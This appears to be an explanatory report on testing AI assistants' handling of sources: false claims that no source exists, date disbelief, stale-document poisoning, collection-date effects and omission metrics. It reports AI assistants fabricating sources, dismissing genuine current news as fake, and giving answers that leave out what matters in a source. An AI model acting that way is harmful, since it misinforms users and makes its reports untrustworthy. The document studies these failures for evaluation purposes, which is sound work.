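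| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Says "none" when there is a known source | 20 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Says "none" when a thorough search found nothing | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Offers a source when a thorough search found nothing | 30 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

Assistant A denies that real sources exist four times as often as B. When there is probably no source, B offers one more than twice as often as A. Some of these sources will be fabricated, and others will be real documents about something else. The tester should check each one, because it could also be a genuine source that the searcher missed, in which case the question belongs in the first half for both assistants.

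Over the whole test, A makes 50 errors and B makes 75. But real questions aren't split evenly between those with sources and those without. If 90% of them have sources, the expected results for 1,000 questions are different.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials (900 questions with sources) | 180 | 45 |
| Correct denials (100 questions without) | 70 | 30 |
| Share of denials that are wrong | 180 / 250 = 72% | 45 / 75 = 60% |
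| Sources offered where none exist | 30 | 70 |
| Total errors | 210 | 115 |

Most denials from both assistants are wrong, even though B denies only 5% of the sources that exist. Questions with sources are so much more common than questions without them that even a small error rate produces more false denials than correct ones.

B now makes fewer errors than A. They would make the same number if about 73% of questions had sources. This comparison treats both kinds of error as equally bad, but one may be worse than the other. A false denial could lead a doctor to ignore a real warning about a drug, while an invented source might waste an hour of a student's time in the library. Testers should report both rates so that readers can decide how much weight to give each.

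A hundred questions per half is also rather few. B's 5 false denials are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%. If its rate on the other half is held at 30%, the share of its denials that are wrong could be from 38% to 77%. The test therefore can't establish that B's denials are more reliable than A's.

When grading, "I found nothing" after a real search should have its own category, because it is an honest report even if a source exists. Refusals and failed searches need separate categories too. If a model does the grading, its instructions should state that a source that doesn't mention a claim hasn't refuted it. According to *LLMpedia* (2026), a model judge without this rule confuses a missing mention with a refutation.

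### Making assistants readier to say that they found nothing

The trade-off between the two errors also appears in attempts to fix them. In Chandradevan and colleagues' test, the search tool normally returned a few loosely related passages even after the researchers had deleted every useful one. Given these passages, three of the models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5) answered wrongly 64.5% of the time on average and said they didn't know 24.4% of the time. When the tool instead reported that it had found no reliable results, wrong answers fell to 10.5% and "I don't know" answers rose to 83.7%.

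That gain depended on a tool that always detected correctly when the answer was missing. The most sensitive realistic detector, a model judge, caught 61% to 71% of the unanswerable questions put to Qwen3-8B, but it also reported finding nothing for 28% to 36% of the answerable ones. A model that relies on one of these false reports will tell the user that it found nothing when the evidence was there.

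Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 mostly ignored the tool's report and answered from memory. An instruction to answer "unknown" when there was no supporting evidence had more effect. On one set of questions, it raised Opus 5.5's rate of "unknown" answers from 0.4% to 21.4%. But correct answers from memory fell from 41.6% to 22.2%, while wrong answers barely changed, from 52.9% to 50.6%. Most of the added "unknown" answers therefore replaced correct ones, which may be acceptable if users need every answer to have a source.

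Search can also turn a correct denial into an error. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) describes a request to name two dragons that a cotton rat can eat. GPT-4o-mini explained that dragons are mythical when it answered without search, but with search it found pages about animals that eat cotton rats and reversed the question. In a more realistic case, Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan asked four chatbots whether internationally known artists had criticised Armenia's prime minister (*How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, 2026). The chatbots said yes in 11 of 24 responses, but the journalists could find no such criticism.

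### What an empty search shows

Suppose that 80 of every 100 questions of some type have a source, and that a search finds it 70% of the time. The search then misses 24 of the 80 sources. It also finds nothing for the 20 questions without a source, so 44 searches come back empty. A source exists in 24 of those 44 cases:

chance that a source exists after one empty search = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.44 ≈ 0.55

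An empty search therefore leaves it slightly more likely than not that a source exists. A second, independent search with the same success rate would miss 30% of the remaining 24 sources, or 7.2:

chance after two independent empty searches = 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.2) ≈ 0.26

A third empty search would reduce the chance that a source exists to about 10%. That chance also depends on how often questions of this type have a source. If only 20% do, one empty search leaves a chance of about 7%.

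Repeated searches are rarely independent. The same assistant tends to search with similar words, in the same language, on the same search engine. If a study is missing from that engine's index or uses the term "avian vocalisation" instead of "birdsong", every search may miss it for the same reason.

Suppose that 16 of the 80 sources are missing from the index and that each search finds 87.5% of the other 64. The first search still finds 56 sources, or 70%. The second search misses the 16 again and 1 other, so the chance that a source exists after both fail is 17 / 37, or about 0.46 instead of 0.26. Repeating the search can never lower that chance below 16 / 36, or about 0.44. Searching a second catalogue or in another language would help more than another ten searches of the same index. A second assistant may not help if it uses the same search engine.

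Testers can estimate the 70% by running the search on questions with known sources. The estimate will probably be too high, because the sources testers know tend to be easy to find. A search could easily miss one obscure thesis, but it is much less likely to miss all 20 birdsong studies, so an empty search is better evidence that there is no large body of research than that there is no research at all.

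### What a negative answer should disclose

*Traceable Scholarship* (2026) suggests a form of words that limits a negative statement to "the current knowledge base and retrieval scope". This avoids claiming too much, but users also need to know what that scope was. A justified negative answer should disclose:

- exactly what the assistant looked for, and whether the conclusion is about its search, the published record or the event itself
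- where and when it searched, with the main search terms and languages
- which searches failed and which relevant pages it couldn't open
- any restriction that kept it from searching or answering
- the closest evidence it found
- whether any list it relied on is complete for the question.

For example, an assistant might write: "I found no study of whether birdsong in offices reduces headaches. On 30 June 2026 I searched PubMed and Google Scholar in English for 'birdsong', 'nature sounds' and 'headache'. I couldn't open two papers that looked relevant, and I didn't search for theses. The closest studies measured sick leave, so I can't tell whether birdsong affects headaches."

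If the assistant has checked a complete official list, it can answer no and name the list. Whether or not it has checked such a list, the tester should compare its account of the search with the search log, because the details of a search can also be fabricated.

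## Testing how assistants treat sources newer than their training

An assistant must search to answer questions about events after its training cutoff, and it can fail in three ways. It may answer without searching. It may find a genuine current source but reject it (date disbelief). Or it may rely on a source that was right when it came out but no longer is. As with false absence claims, testers need the search log and a second run to tell these failures apart.

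| Failure | What the log shows | What to change in the second run |
|---|---|---|
| No search | No query before the answer | Force a search |
| Date disbelief | A current source in the results, and reasoning or an answer that rejects it | Give the same text an earlier date |
| Stale source | An answer that follows an older page | Replace the older page with a current one |

Suppose an assistant gets 30 of 100 questions about recent events wrong. When the tester forces it to search, it gets 18 wrong. When the tester pastes in a current article that answers each question, it gets 6 wrong. About 12 errors came from not searching, and another 12 from searches that missed the current article or from relying on older pages. In the last 6, the assistant disbelieved or misread the article. This split is rough because answers vary between runs and an assistant may treat pasted text with more suspicion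 than a page it found itself.

### Finding out when the training data end

To choose the questions, testers have to know which events are new to the model. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimated this from 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events between 2021 and 2025, about seven per week. Models answered the questions without search, and an algorithm looked for dates after which their scores dropped.

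For xAI's Grok-4, scores dropped on news from late 2024, which matches the company's stated cutoff of November 2024. When asked, the model gave its cutoff as November 2023. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, scores dropped on news from September 2023, although the stated cutoff was July 2024 and the model gave September 2021. Asking a model for its cutoff is clearly unreliable, and the developer's date may be too late for practical purposes. Scores can also drop more than once. Claude Sonnet 4's fell on news from February 2023 and again on news from December 2024, so it had only partial knowledge of the period between.

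Training a model to decline questions about recent events may cause part of a drop. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of the questions after its second drop. Events after the model's release are the safest choice for testing date disbelief, but the developer of a hosted model may update it without changing its name.

### Answering without a search

The best-known case is from 3 January 2026, when US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Garcia Cano and Toropin (2026), of the Associated Press, reported the American announcement in an article stamped 8:35 a.m. Eastern time. That day, Brian Barrett of the magazine *Wired* asked several assistants about the capture. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, reports that ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity replied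 that no credible reporting supported the premise and that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025", and suggested that the user had seen misinformation. Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, adds that Claude and Google's assistant did not make this mistake.

CJR calls Perplexity's answer technically accurate because it included the words "as of late 2025". This seems too generous, because the answer also stated, without a date, that no invasion had led to Maduro's capture, which was false.

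*Wired* described the errors as "expected behavior" because of the models' training cutoffs. The version of ChatGPT tested had a cutoff of September 2024. The Tow Center disagreed. When it asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the system searched inconsistently. It considers a product defective if the company advertises live search but the product doesn't use it for a simple news question.

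*Wired* is right about a model on its own, but the Tow Center's description fits the product better, because users can't see or control the decision to search. It is less clear that this decision was inconsistent. Marcus also got a correct answer from ChatGPT, a couple of hours after reading about the failure, and assumed that OpenAI had already patched the problem. He had no direct evidence of a patch, but one would explain the Tow Center's result too. Chance would also explain it. If ChatGPT searched on 80% of runs, a failure followed by a success would occur in 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of pairs of runs.

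Repeated runs close together would help to distinguish these explanations. A tester could ask the question 20 times within an hour and calculate

search rate = runs with a search / all runs.

A rate far from both 0% and 100% would show that the decision varies even when nothing has changed. Repeating the set after six hours, a day and three days would show whether the rate rises gradually as coverage spreads or suddenly, as it might after a patch.

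Perplexity's spokesperson gave *Wired* a different explanation, saying that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which led it to use less computing power on the answer and possibly to use stale data. If so, the wording or context of a question can affect how current the answer is, so testers should try several versions. For example, an assistant could mistake "Who is the president of Venezuela?" for a question about a settled fact, although it needs a search just as much as "What happened in Caracas today?", which plainly asks for news.

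This failure probably does the most damage on questions that don't look like news. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, without search, whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The model applied older, less protective American limits and did not mention that the EU had adopted this value as its limit in February 2024. A user would have had no reason to suspect the answer was out of date.

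### Genuine sources treated as fake

In an extreme case of date disbelief, Gemini 3 would not accept that the year was 2025 when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it that November. When he showed it current articles and images, it called them fake and pointed out supposed signs of AI generation in real Wikipedia entries. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reproduces his account, and Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) dates the test to the day before the model's release.

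Karpathy then noticed he had left the search tool off. When he turned it on, Gemini searched and accepted the date. He also thought the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, might have been out of date. The lack of a search tool and a possibly wrong date justified uncertainty, but not calling the articles forgeries.

Search does not always stop an assistant from treating sources newer than its training as fictional. In February 2026, a user of Gemini 3 Pro published excerpts from its reasoning. For a question about who leads the US Department of War, the search returned genuine pages from 2026, which the reasoning called "alternate reality or satire", although the answer was correct. For another question, the reasoning treated real AI models as speculative because they were newer than its training data. The user found that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable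 answer.

A tester who read only the answers would have missed the disbelief in these cases, and in one that Alice Blair describes in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*. She asked Gemini to edit a factual newsletter about AI. In its reasoning, Gemini called the text "purely fictional" and doubted that GPT-5 existed, but its suggested edits showed no sign of this. Testers should grade the visible reasoning separately from the answer. Disbelief that appears only in the reasoning wastes time and may affect later steps, but it hasn't yet misinformed anyone.

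In *CoPilot giving repeated false information about US capture of Maduro*, Coleman (2026) complains that on 2 May 2026, four months after the US captured Maduro, Copilot told the user that the capture was fake news and dismissed links and screenshots from *The New York Times* and the US government as not real. The complaint is uncorroborated. It includes no search log or model name, and the only reply on Microsoft's help page is AI-generated. It is a good reason to run a test, but it can't show how often Copilot makes this error.

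User reports also suggest that the same model can behave differently in different products. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right date in the web app but gave the date as May 2024 in AI Studio, a tool for developers. Someone replied that the web app gives the model tools for finding the date. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user of Google's coding tool reported that all the links it gave led to error pages, while the web app gave good, current links. Testers should record which tools the product gives the model and what date, if any, the system prompt contains.

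An assistant can also contradict a current source without calling it fake, as ChatGPT did when it named the wrong pope. Testers should grade such an answer as contradicted by its source, not as date disbelief, because the model may have misread the page.

### Where date disbelief comes from

Every model has a training cutoff, but models differ in how they treat newer documents, so old training data can't fully explain date disbelief. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind looked for the cause in supervised fine-tuning, the training stage in which a model learns from example prompts and answers. The team was studying why removing bad examples at this stage often fails to remove bad behaviour. It measured date disbelief with 800 prompts to summarise documents dated 2026.

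The experiment compared Google's training examples for Gemini 3 Flash, a model that showed date disbelief after fine-tuning, with those for Olmo 3, which did not. The researchers took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's set and prepared several versions with the same prompts but different answers. One version kept the original Olmo answers, and the others had answers from models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. They then fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash, which had no earlier fine-tuning, on each version.

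Date disbelief appeared after training on the Gemini answers but not after training on the Olmo ones. The base model and prompts were the same, so the difference came from the answers. The results for the Kimi and GLM answers supported this conclusion. In random mixes of Gemini and Olmo answers, disbelief rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers.

They next looked at the prompts that mention dates, which made up roughly 5–10% of the total.

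| Answers to prompts that mention dates | Answers to all other prompts | Date disbelief after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo | Present |
| Olmo | Gemini | Absent |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini | Almost as strong as with all the Gemini answers |

The first row shows that a few hundred Gemini answers about dates were enough to cause the behaviour. Deleting those answers barely helped (last row), but replacing them with Olmo answers worked.

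The team thinks the model learns disbelief most strongly from Gemini's answers about dates, but that disbelief also fits the rest of Gemini's style. If the date examples are missing, the model relies on what it learned from the other Gemini answers. If Olmo answers replace them, it has several hundred examples of handling dates normally. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not identify what in the other Gemini answers teaches the model this behaviour.

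The team presents the experiment as an informal update with preliminary results, and it covers one base model. It also doesn't show how Gemini 3.1 Pro acquired the habit. Blair suspected that Google had trained Gemini too heavily on artificial tests, so it mistook unfamiliar situations for tests. The experiment is compatible with this, since the habit could have started in that training and passed to other models through Gemini's answers.

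Date disbelief may not be specific to Google's models. A commenter on the update ran a quick comparison of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B with two of Google's open models, Gemma3-27B and Gemma4-31B. The Gemma models showed date disbelief, but not much more often than Qwen. The commenter asked for access to the 800 prompts, so the comparison presumably used different ones, and its rates may not match DeepMind's.

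A model's training cutoff doesn't predict how it will treat newer documents. Two versions of Gemini 3 Flash with the same gap in their knowledge behaved differently after training on different answers. Testers therefore have to repeat the test for each model, and again after an update.

### Relying on an outdated source

An assistant that readily accepts what it finds can have the opposite problem. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in online platform policies. For example, in 2024 the US Supreme Court overturned *Chevron*, a long-standing rule that courts should defer to federal agencies' readings of the law.

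The researchers first asked each question without any document. If the model answered correctly, they asked again with one outdated document and calculated

poisoning rate = answers that are no longer correct with the outdated document / questions answered correctly without it.

When the prompt gave the document's year but no instructions about it, the poisoning rate on medical questions was 30% for Llama-3.1-8B and 37% for Qwen2.5-7B. When the prompt told the models to follow the document wherever it conflicted with their knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%.

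With that instruction and a label calling the document the "most current", rates for four open models ranged from 66% to 91% in medicine and from 17% to 35% in software. Law and platform policy were mostly in between. These figures are only somewhat alarming, because a model that follows the document has done what the prompt asked. The 30% and 37% are more relevant to an ordinary search, but even there the "document" was a single recommendation with a year attached. A real page might contain clues to its age, and a real search might return newer pages alongside it.

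Larger models did no better overall. GPT-5.5, which answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without a document, changed 74 of 83 correct medical answers after seeing an outdated document. The prompt probably included the same instruction, so we can't use this result to estimate how often GPT-5.5 would be misled in normal use.

When Ahmed and colleagues supplied a current document instead, models that had been wrong answered correctly 97% to 100% of the time. A model that copied every document would also score 100%, so testers need both the outdated and the current version of each document to tell whether a model is assessing the document's content or just copying it.

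Asking a model whether a source is outdated is a poor substitute for this test. In a separate experiment, Llama labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, but gave the same label to 39 of the 87 current ones. Models also sometimes recognised that a recommendation might be outdated and followed it anyway.

### Changing only the date

An old document and a new one differ in content as well as date, so testers have to hold the content fixed to measure the effect of the date. There are three useful versions of this test.

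| What changes | What stays the same | What a good assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| The date on the document | Its text and today's date | Accepts it equally often, provided that neither date is in the future |
| The date the question asks about | The document | Changes its answer once the document no longer applies |
| The date on which the system collected each document | The texts, their own dates and the question | Gives the same answer |

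This version measures date disbelief by changing only the date on a document. The tester writes 100 short reports of minor invented events, such as a town council opening a library, and makes two copies of each, one dated a year before the model's cutoff and the other dated after the cutoff but before today. The tester includes today's date in the prompt and asks for a summary. Search has to be off, or the assistant could look up the library and correctly report that it doesn't exist. Real articles are less suitable because their content, such as a mention of the 2026 World Cup, can reveal their age even after the date is changed.

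Suppose the assistant doubts 30 of the reports with the newer date and 12 with the older one. Ten reports attract doubt with either date, 20 only with the newer date and 2 only with the older one. The newer date raises the rate of doubt by 18 points. For paired results like these, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(20 + 2 − (20 − 2)² / 100) / 100 = 0.085, or 8.5 points.

The effect is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. The 12 reports doubted with the older date are the baseline. Without that baseline, a tester would have blamed the date for all 30. Adding a second set of reports about startling events would show whether a recent date increases doubt more when the story is surprising.

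A model judge that grades the summaries may have the same fault, as some did in the *HALLMARK* tests. The judge should receive the document and today's date, and should grade only whether the summary treats the document as real.

The correct answer can depend on the date the question asks about. Suppose a health agency recommended playing birdsong in offices in 2021 and withdrew the advice in March 2026. Given the 2021 text, an assistant should tell an employer that the agency recommends birdsong if the question is set in January 2026, but not if it is set in June 2026.

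Ahmed and colleagues ran this test on 50 of their cases and measured

applicability gap = share of old answers while the advice applies − share of old answers after it lapses.

A perfect score is 1, and a model that always follows the document scores 0. The table shows the gap for prompts that contained only the dates and for prompts that also stated when the advice lapsed.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
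|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The researchers conclude that models can use information about validity but don't reliably work it out from dates. But the test in the first column is rather harsh, because a 2021 date on a piece of advice doesn't show that an agency withdrew it in 2026. The model has to know that already, and Llama 3.1's training data end in December 2023, before the court overturned *Chevron*. The low scores could therefore reflect missing knowledge as much as poor use of dates. A tester can check this by first asking the model, without giving it the document, whether and when the advice changed.

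**The date of collection.** A system may also attach the date it fetched a page, which doesn't show how old the text is. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested models by giving them two versions of a Wikipedia article and asking about a date after the newer version. In one example, the older version had the ice hockey player Jordan Harris at the Columbus Blue Jackets and the newer one had him at the Boston Bruins. The question was about 16 July 2025, so the Bruins were the right answer. Each version had its own date and a collection date.

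The researchers gave one version a collection date of 16 July and the other 17 July, then swapped the dates and changed nothing else. On 595 articles, five open models gave the right answer 38 to 51 percentage points less often when the older version had the collection date that matched the question. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy fell from 77% to 28%. In a smaller test, telling the models not to choose by collection date made little difference.

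The effect seems to occur because a collection date matches or nearly matches the date in the question, since swapping collection dates that fell months later changed accuracy by about six points at most. The dates were artificial, so the results don't show how often a real search tool would cause the error. But the situation could easily arise if a system fetches an old archived page today and stored a newer page yesterday.

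Current models did much better. On 128 articles, the swap lowered the scores of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 by between 0.4 and 2.3 points, and none of these losses was clearly different from zero. Memory doesn't seem to explain this, because the losses were similarly small on questions the models got wrong without the articles. On 128 invented records, both models gave the right answer every time at high effort. At low effort, Claude's score fell by 14 points, but almost all its answers still included the right fact. The scoring required an exact match, so it marked many longer answers wrong.

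GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both reason before they answer, but reasoning alone isn't enough to prevent a large loss. Switching it on in Qwen3.5-35B reduced that model's loss from 30 points to 11, while Nemotron-3-Nano lost 52 points with reasoning on. The test included no questions about whether a document was real, so these results also don't show how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 would do on date disbelief.

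Oh and colleagues recommend testing with the documents in both orders, and with collection dates both before and after the date in the question. They also recommend counting how often the answer contains the outdated fact, to separate real mistakes from differences in wording.

### When doubt about a surprising source is reasonable

A tester shouldn't count every expression of doubt as an error. After Maduro's capture, fake pictures spread along with the true news. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* used an AI watermark detector to show that some of the images were made with Google's AI tools. PolitiFact found unreadable text and inaccurate flags in pictures and videos of supposed celebrations and protests. An assistant that rejected these images would have been right, as long as it didn't also deny the capture.

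In these cases, the fact-checkers pointed to specific faults in the images. A date later than today is a fault, and so is a web address that imitates a news organisation's. A model should expect to see dates after its training cutoff, so they don't count as faults. If a system prompt wrongly gives the year as 2024, a document from 2025 will appear to come from the future, and whoever wrote the prompt is responsible for the error.

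The strength of the source should also count. Suppose that, before anyone has seen a source, the chance that a dramatic event of this kind has happened is 1%. A major news agency would report it 95% of the time if it had happened and 0.01% of the time if it had not. After a report on the agency's own website, the chance is

(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.99.

An anonymous post with a photo might appear 95% of the time if the event had happened and 20% of the time if it had not, so seeing one would raise the chance that the event happened from 1% to only about 5%. These numbers are invented, but they show why an assistant can reasonably doubt the post and not the agency's report. A screenshot of the report deserves less trust than the website, since anyone can forge a screenshot. The initial 1% should also rise with the time since the training cutoff, because more surprising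 things happen in two years than in two months.

Like the test for false absence claims, a test of date disbelief therefore needs two halves, one of genuine sources and one of fakes, matched for date and subject. The tester reports how many genuine sources the assistant rejects and how many fakes it accepts.

The best response to a genuine document also depends on whether the assistant can search. If it can, it should look for other reports before it calls the document false. If it can't, it might write, "This article is newer than my training data, and I can't check it here," and then summarise the article as the user asked.

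## Measuring what an answer leaves out

An answer can mislead even when all its citations are correct, by leaving out the part of a source that matters most. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked ChatGPT whether climate change was getting better, ChatGPT answered that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*, the cited source also explained that only 29 of those events had enough data, so climate change had intensified 25 of the 29.

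The share is therefore 25 / 219 = 11% in ChatGPT's version and 25 / 29 = 86% among the events with enough data. The 11% would be right only if climate change had intensified none of the other 190 events. The 86% may not hold for all 219 either, since events with enough data may be unusual. But someone who reads only ChatGPT's sentence will probably conclude that climate change seldom makes extreme weather worse, which the source doesn't support.

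In another of the toolkit's examples, Copilot cited an article based on a radio debate but reported only one of the two opposing views. Both answers could pass a citation check.

### Coverage and lists of required facts

To measure omission, testers start from the reference record and look for its contents in the answer. Coverage is the share of the important items in the record that the answer conveys. Some items matter more than others, so testers can give each one a weight:

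coverage = total weight of the items that the answer conveys / total weight of all the items on the list.

The items are usually short factual statements. Researchers who evaluate search systems often call them nuggets. Testers write the list before they read any answers, then mark each fact as conveyed or missing. Jung and colleagues used a similar method when they split the conclusions of Cochrane reviews into single facts.

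The list of facts an answer should include depends on the answer's length. Fifty words are too few to describe 20 studies but enough to give the balance between them. One way to choose the facts is to ask several people who know the record to answer the question within the word limit, then weight each fact by the number of people who included it. For example, if five people each write 100 words about birdsong and sick leave, a fact that three of them include gets a weight of three. Researchers on summarisation call a similar approach the pyramid method.

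| Fact | Weight (writers who included it) |
|---|---|
| Twelve studies found less sick leave and eight found no effect | 5 |
| The studies were equally large and well run | 4 |
| The average fall in sick leave in the twelve studies | 2 |
| The date of the latest study | 1 |

An answer with only the first and third facts has a coverage of 7 / 12 = 58%. An answer with everything except the first fact also scores 7 / 12, although it omits the main result. Weights alone can't prevent this, so testers should also mark a few facts as essential and report how many answers contain all of them.

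### Six studies out of 20

Suppose an assistant answers the birdsong question by citing six studies, all of which found less sick leave, and describes each one correctly. Its citation precision is 6 / 6 = 100%. The 20 studies are equally large and well run, so they have equal weight, and coverage is 6 / 20 = 30%.

Suppose 12 studies found an effect and 8 did not, and an answer cites six studies, all of which found an effect. The answer covers only 30% of the record, but its main problem is that it omits every study that found no effect. An answer that cited four studies with an effect and two without would also cover 30%, but it would represent the record fairly. Testers should therefore calculate coverage separately for each group. In this example, coverage is 6 / 12 = 50% for the studies that found an effect and 0 / 8 = 0% for those that did not.

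A random choice of six studies would rarely be this one-sided. The chance that all six found an effect is

12/20 × 11/19 × 10/18 × 9/17 × 8/16 × 7/15 = 0.024, or about 2%.

The assistant probably didn't choose at random, but the calculation can't show whether the imbalance came from the search engine, the assistant's search terms or its writing. In a test of 100 such questions, about two answers would be this unbalanced by chance, so a single case is weak evidence that the assistant regularly does this.

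### How searching can tilt the evidence

An agent that first reads a study in favour of birdsong may search for more like it and stop before it finds any that showed no effect. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate how far the documents an agent reads differ from the full set. Each document gets a score from −1 to 1 for the direction of its evidence, and the average score of the documents the agent read is compared with the target, which is the average for the full set. In the birdsong example, 12 of the 20 studies found less sick leave and score 1, while the other 8 found no effect and score 0, so the target is 0.6. The agent read only six studies, all of them positive, so its average was 1.

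A tester who has already coded every document can compare these two averages directly. The method is for cases where the tester knows which documents exist but has scores only for those the agent read. It starts with a model's prediction of every document's score, made before the search. It then corrects the average prediction using the errors on the documents that the agent read:

estimate = average prediction + (1 / K) × sum of [(score − prediction) / (N × p × s)].

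Here N is the number of documents, K is the maximum number of search rounds, p is the probability that the agent would select a given document, and s is the probability that the search reaches a given round. Dividing by p gives less weight to documents that the agent was likely to select.

Suppose an agent reads one birdsong study and is three times as likely to pick any given study with an effect as any given study without one. It picks one with an effect 36 / 44 = 82% of the time, so over many runs the average score of what it reads is 0.82. If the prediction for every study is 0.5, the corrected estimates are

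- after a study with an effect: 0.5 + (1 − 0.5) / (20 × 3/44) = 0.87
- after a study without one: 0.5 + (0 − 0.5) / (20 × 1/44) = −0.60.

Over many runs, these average to the correct 0.6, but each estimate is far off, and −0.60 is impossible for this record. Xiao and colleagues therefore pull the estimate back towards the average prediction. Pulling it halfway would give 0.68 or −0.05. These average 0.55 over many runs, which is slightly too low, but they vary much less. Xiao and colleagues call the full method CESS.

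They tested it on 200 medical questions with 3,169 candidate studies, and on 36 debatable claims that a public deep research agent investigated in a closed collection of documents. They ran each search with the supporting documents ranked first, then again with the opposing documents first. The table shows the average error and how much the estimate changed with the ranking. For the public agent, the table covers the first two documents of each search.

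| Estimate | Medical questions: error | Medical questions: change with ranking | Public agent: error | Public agent: change with ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the documents read | 0.174 | 0.245 | 0.573 | 0.585 |
| Prediction alone | 0.257 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| CESS | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.229 | 0.075 |

CESS reduced the error by 9% on the medical questions and by 60% with the public agent. But the prediction alone, which ignores everything the agent read, reduced the public agent's error by 58%, so the correction added very little there. In another test, with up to ten rounds of searching, CESS had a higher error (0.310) than guessing the same value for every question (0.279). The case for CESS is therefore modest. It is strongest on the medical questions, where CESS beat both the prediction and the average of the documents read.

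The effect of ranking is more useful to most testers. When the ranking changed but the available documents stayed the same, the average direction of what the public agent read moved by 0.585 on a scale 2 points wide. The researchers made these rankings one-sided on purpose, so an ordinary search engine would probably have a smaller effect.

CESS can give only a range when the agent had no chance of selecting some of the documents. Suppose the search engine's index lacks 4 of the 20 birdsong studies, all of which found no effect. The average of the 16 studies it can reach is 12 / 16 = 0.75. The tester knows nothing about the other four, whose scores could be anywhere from −1 to 1:

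lowest possible average = 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.4

highest possible average = 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8.

The width of the range is twice the share of documents the agent can't reach. In a simulation by Xiao and colleagues, the ranges contained the true average in all 16,000 cases, but the agent could reach only 3.6% of the documents on average, so a typical range was about 1.93 wide out of a possible 2. A tester learns hardly anything from a range that wide, because it is almost certain to contain the true average.

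The method also needs the probability of every choice the agent made. Companies don't normally publish these probabilities for their assistants. The researchers obtained them by replacing the public agent's search tool with their own, which an outside tester of ChatGPT or Gemini couldn't do.

CESS estimates what the documents support, which doesn't depend on how the agent searched, so it can't measure the effect of a change in search strategy. To measure that effect, the researchers ran 4,800 searches, varying whether the documents were selected by the agent or at random, and whether the agent decided when to stop. The effect of the agent's selections on a given question was fairly consistent across three runs (a correlation of about 0.68), but the effect of its stopping decisions was not (about 0.10). A tester would therefore need many runs per question to show that an agent stopped too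 soon.

### Scoring breadth and depth

*DRBench Pro* applies required-fact scoring on a much larger scale. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) started from 48 Wikipedia articles, such as those on John Snow and the Hugo Award, and followed links outwards for three steps. They turned each link into a required fact about how two subjects are related. This produced 144 research questions with about 306 facts each. The agents received only the question, and a model judge checked their reports against the hidden list of facts.

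The facts form a tree, with ten main branches per question and more detailed facts beneath each one. A fact x counts as 1 if the report covers it and 0 if not, and partial coverage also counts as 0. For a fact with others beneath it,

breadth = 0.6 × x + 0.4 × average breadth of the facts directly beneath it

depth = 0.25 × x + 0.75 × depth beneath it × (1 if the report covers x, 0.75 if not).

A report's breadth is the plain average over the ten branches. Its depth weights the deepest branch most, and each following branch half as much as the one before. The same rule combines the depths of the facts beneath a single fact. The overall score is √(breadth × depth).

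Suppose a question has two branches, each with one main fact and one detail. Both reports below cover two of the four facts.

| Report | Breadth | Depth | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both main facts, no details | 60% | 25% | 39% |
| One main fact and its detail, nothing on the other branch | 50% | 67% | 58% |

A simple count would give each report 50%. The overall score strongly favours the report that leaves out half of the subject, so testers who care about balance should look at breadth separately.

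Huang and colleagues tested 16 agents. The table shows a selection, with the average length of their reports.

| Agent | Overall | Breadth | Depth | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57% | 53% | 62% | 5,273 |
| Grok 4.5 | 51% | 49% | 54% | 1,732 |
| o3 Deep Research | 49% | 46% | 54% | 5,298 |
| Qwen3.8 Max, with the researchers' search tool | 48% | 47% | 50% | 2,302 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 46% | 40% | 54% | 8,987 |
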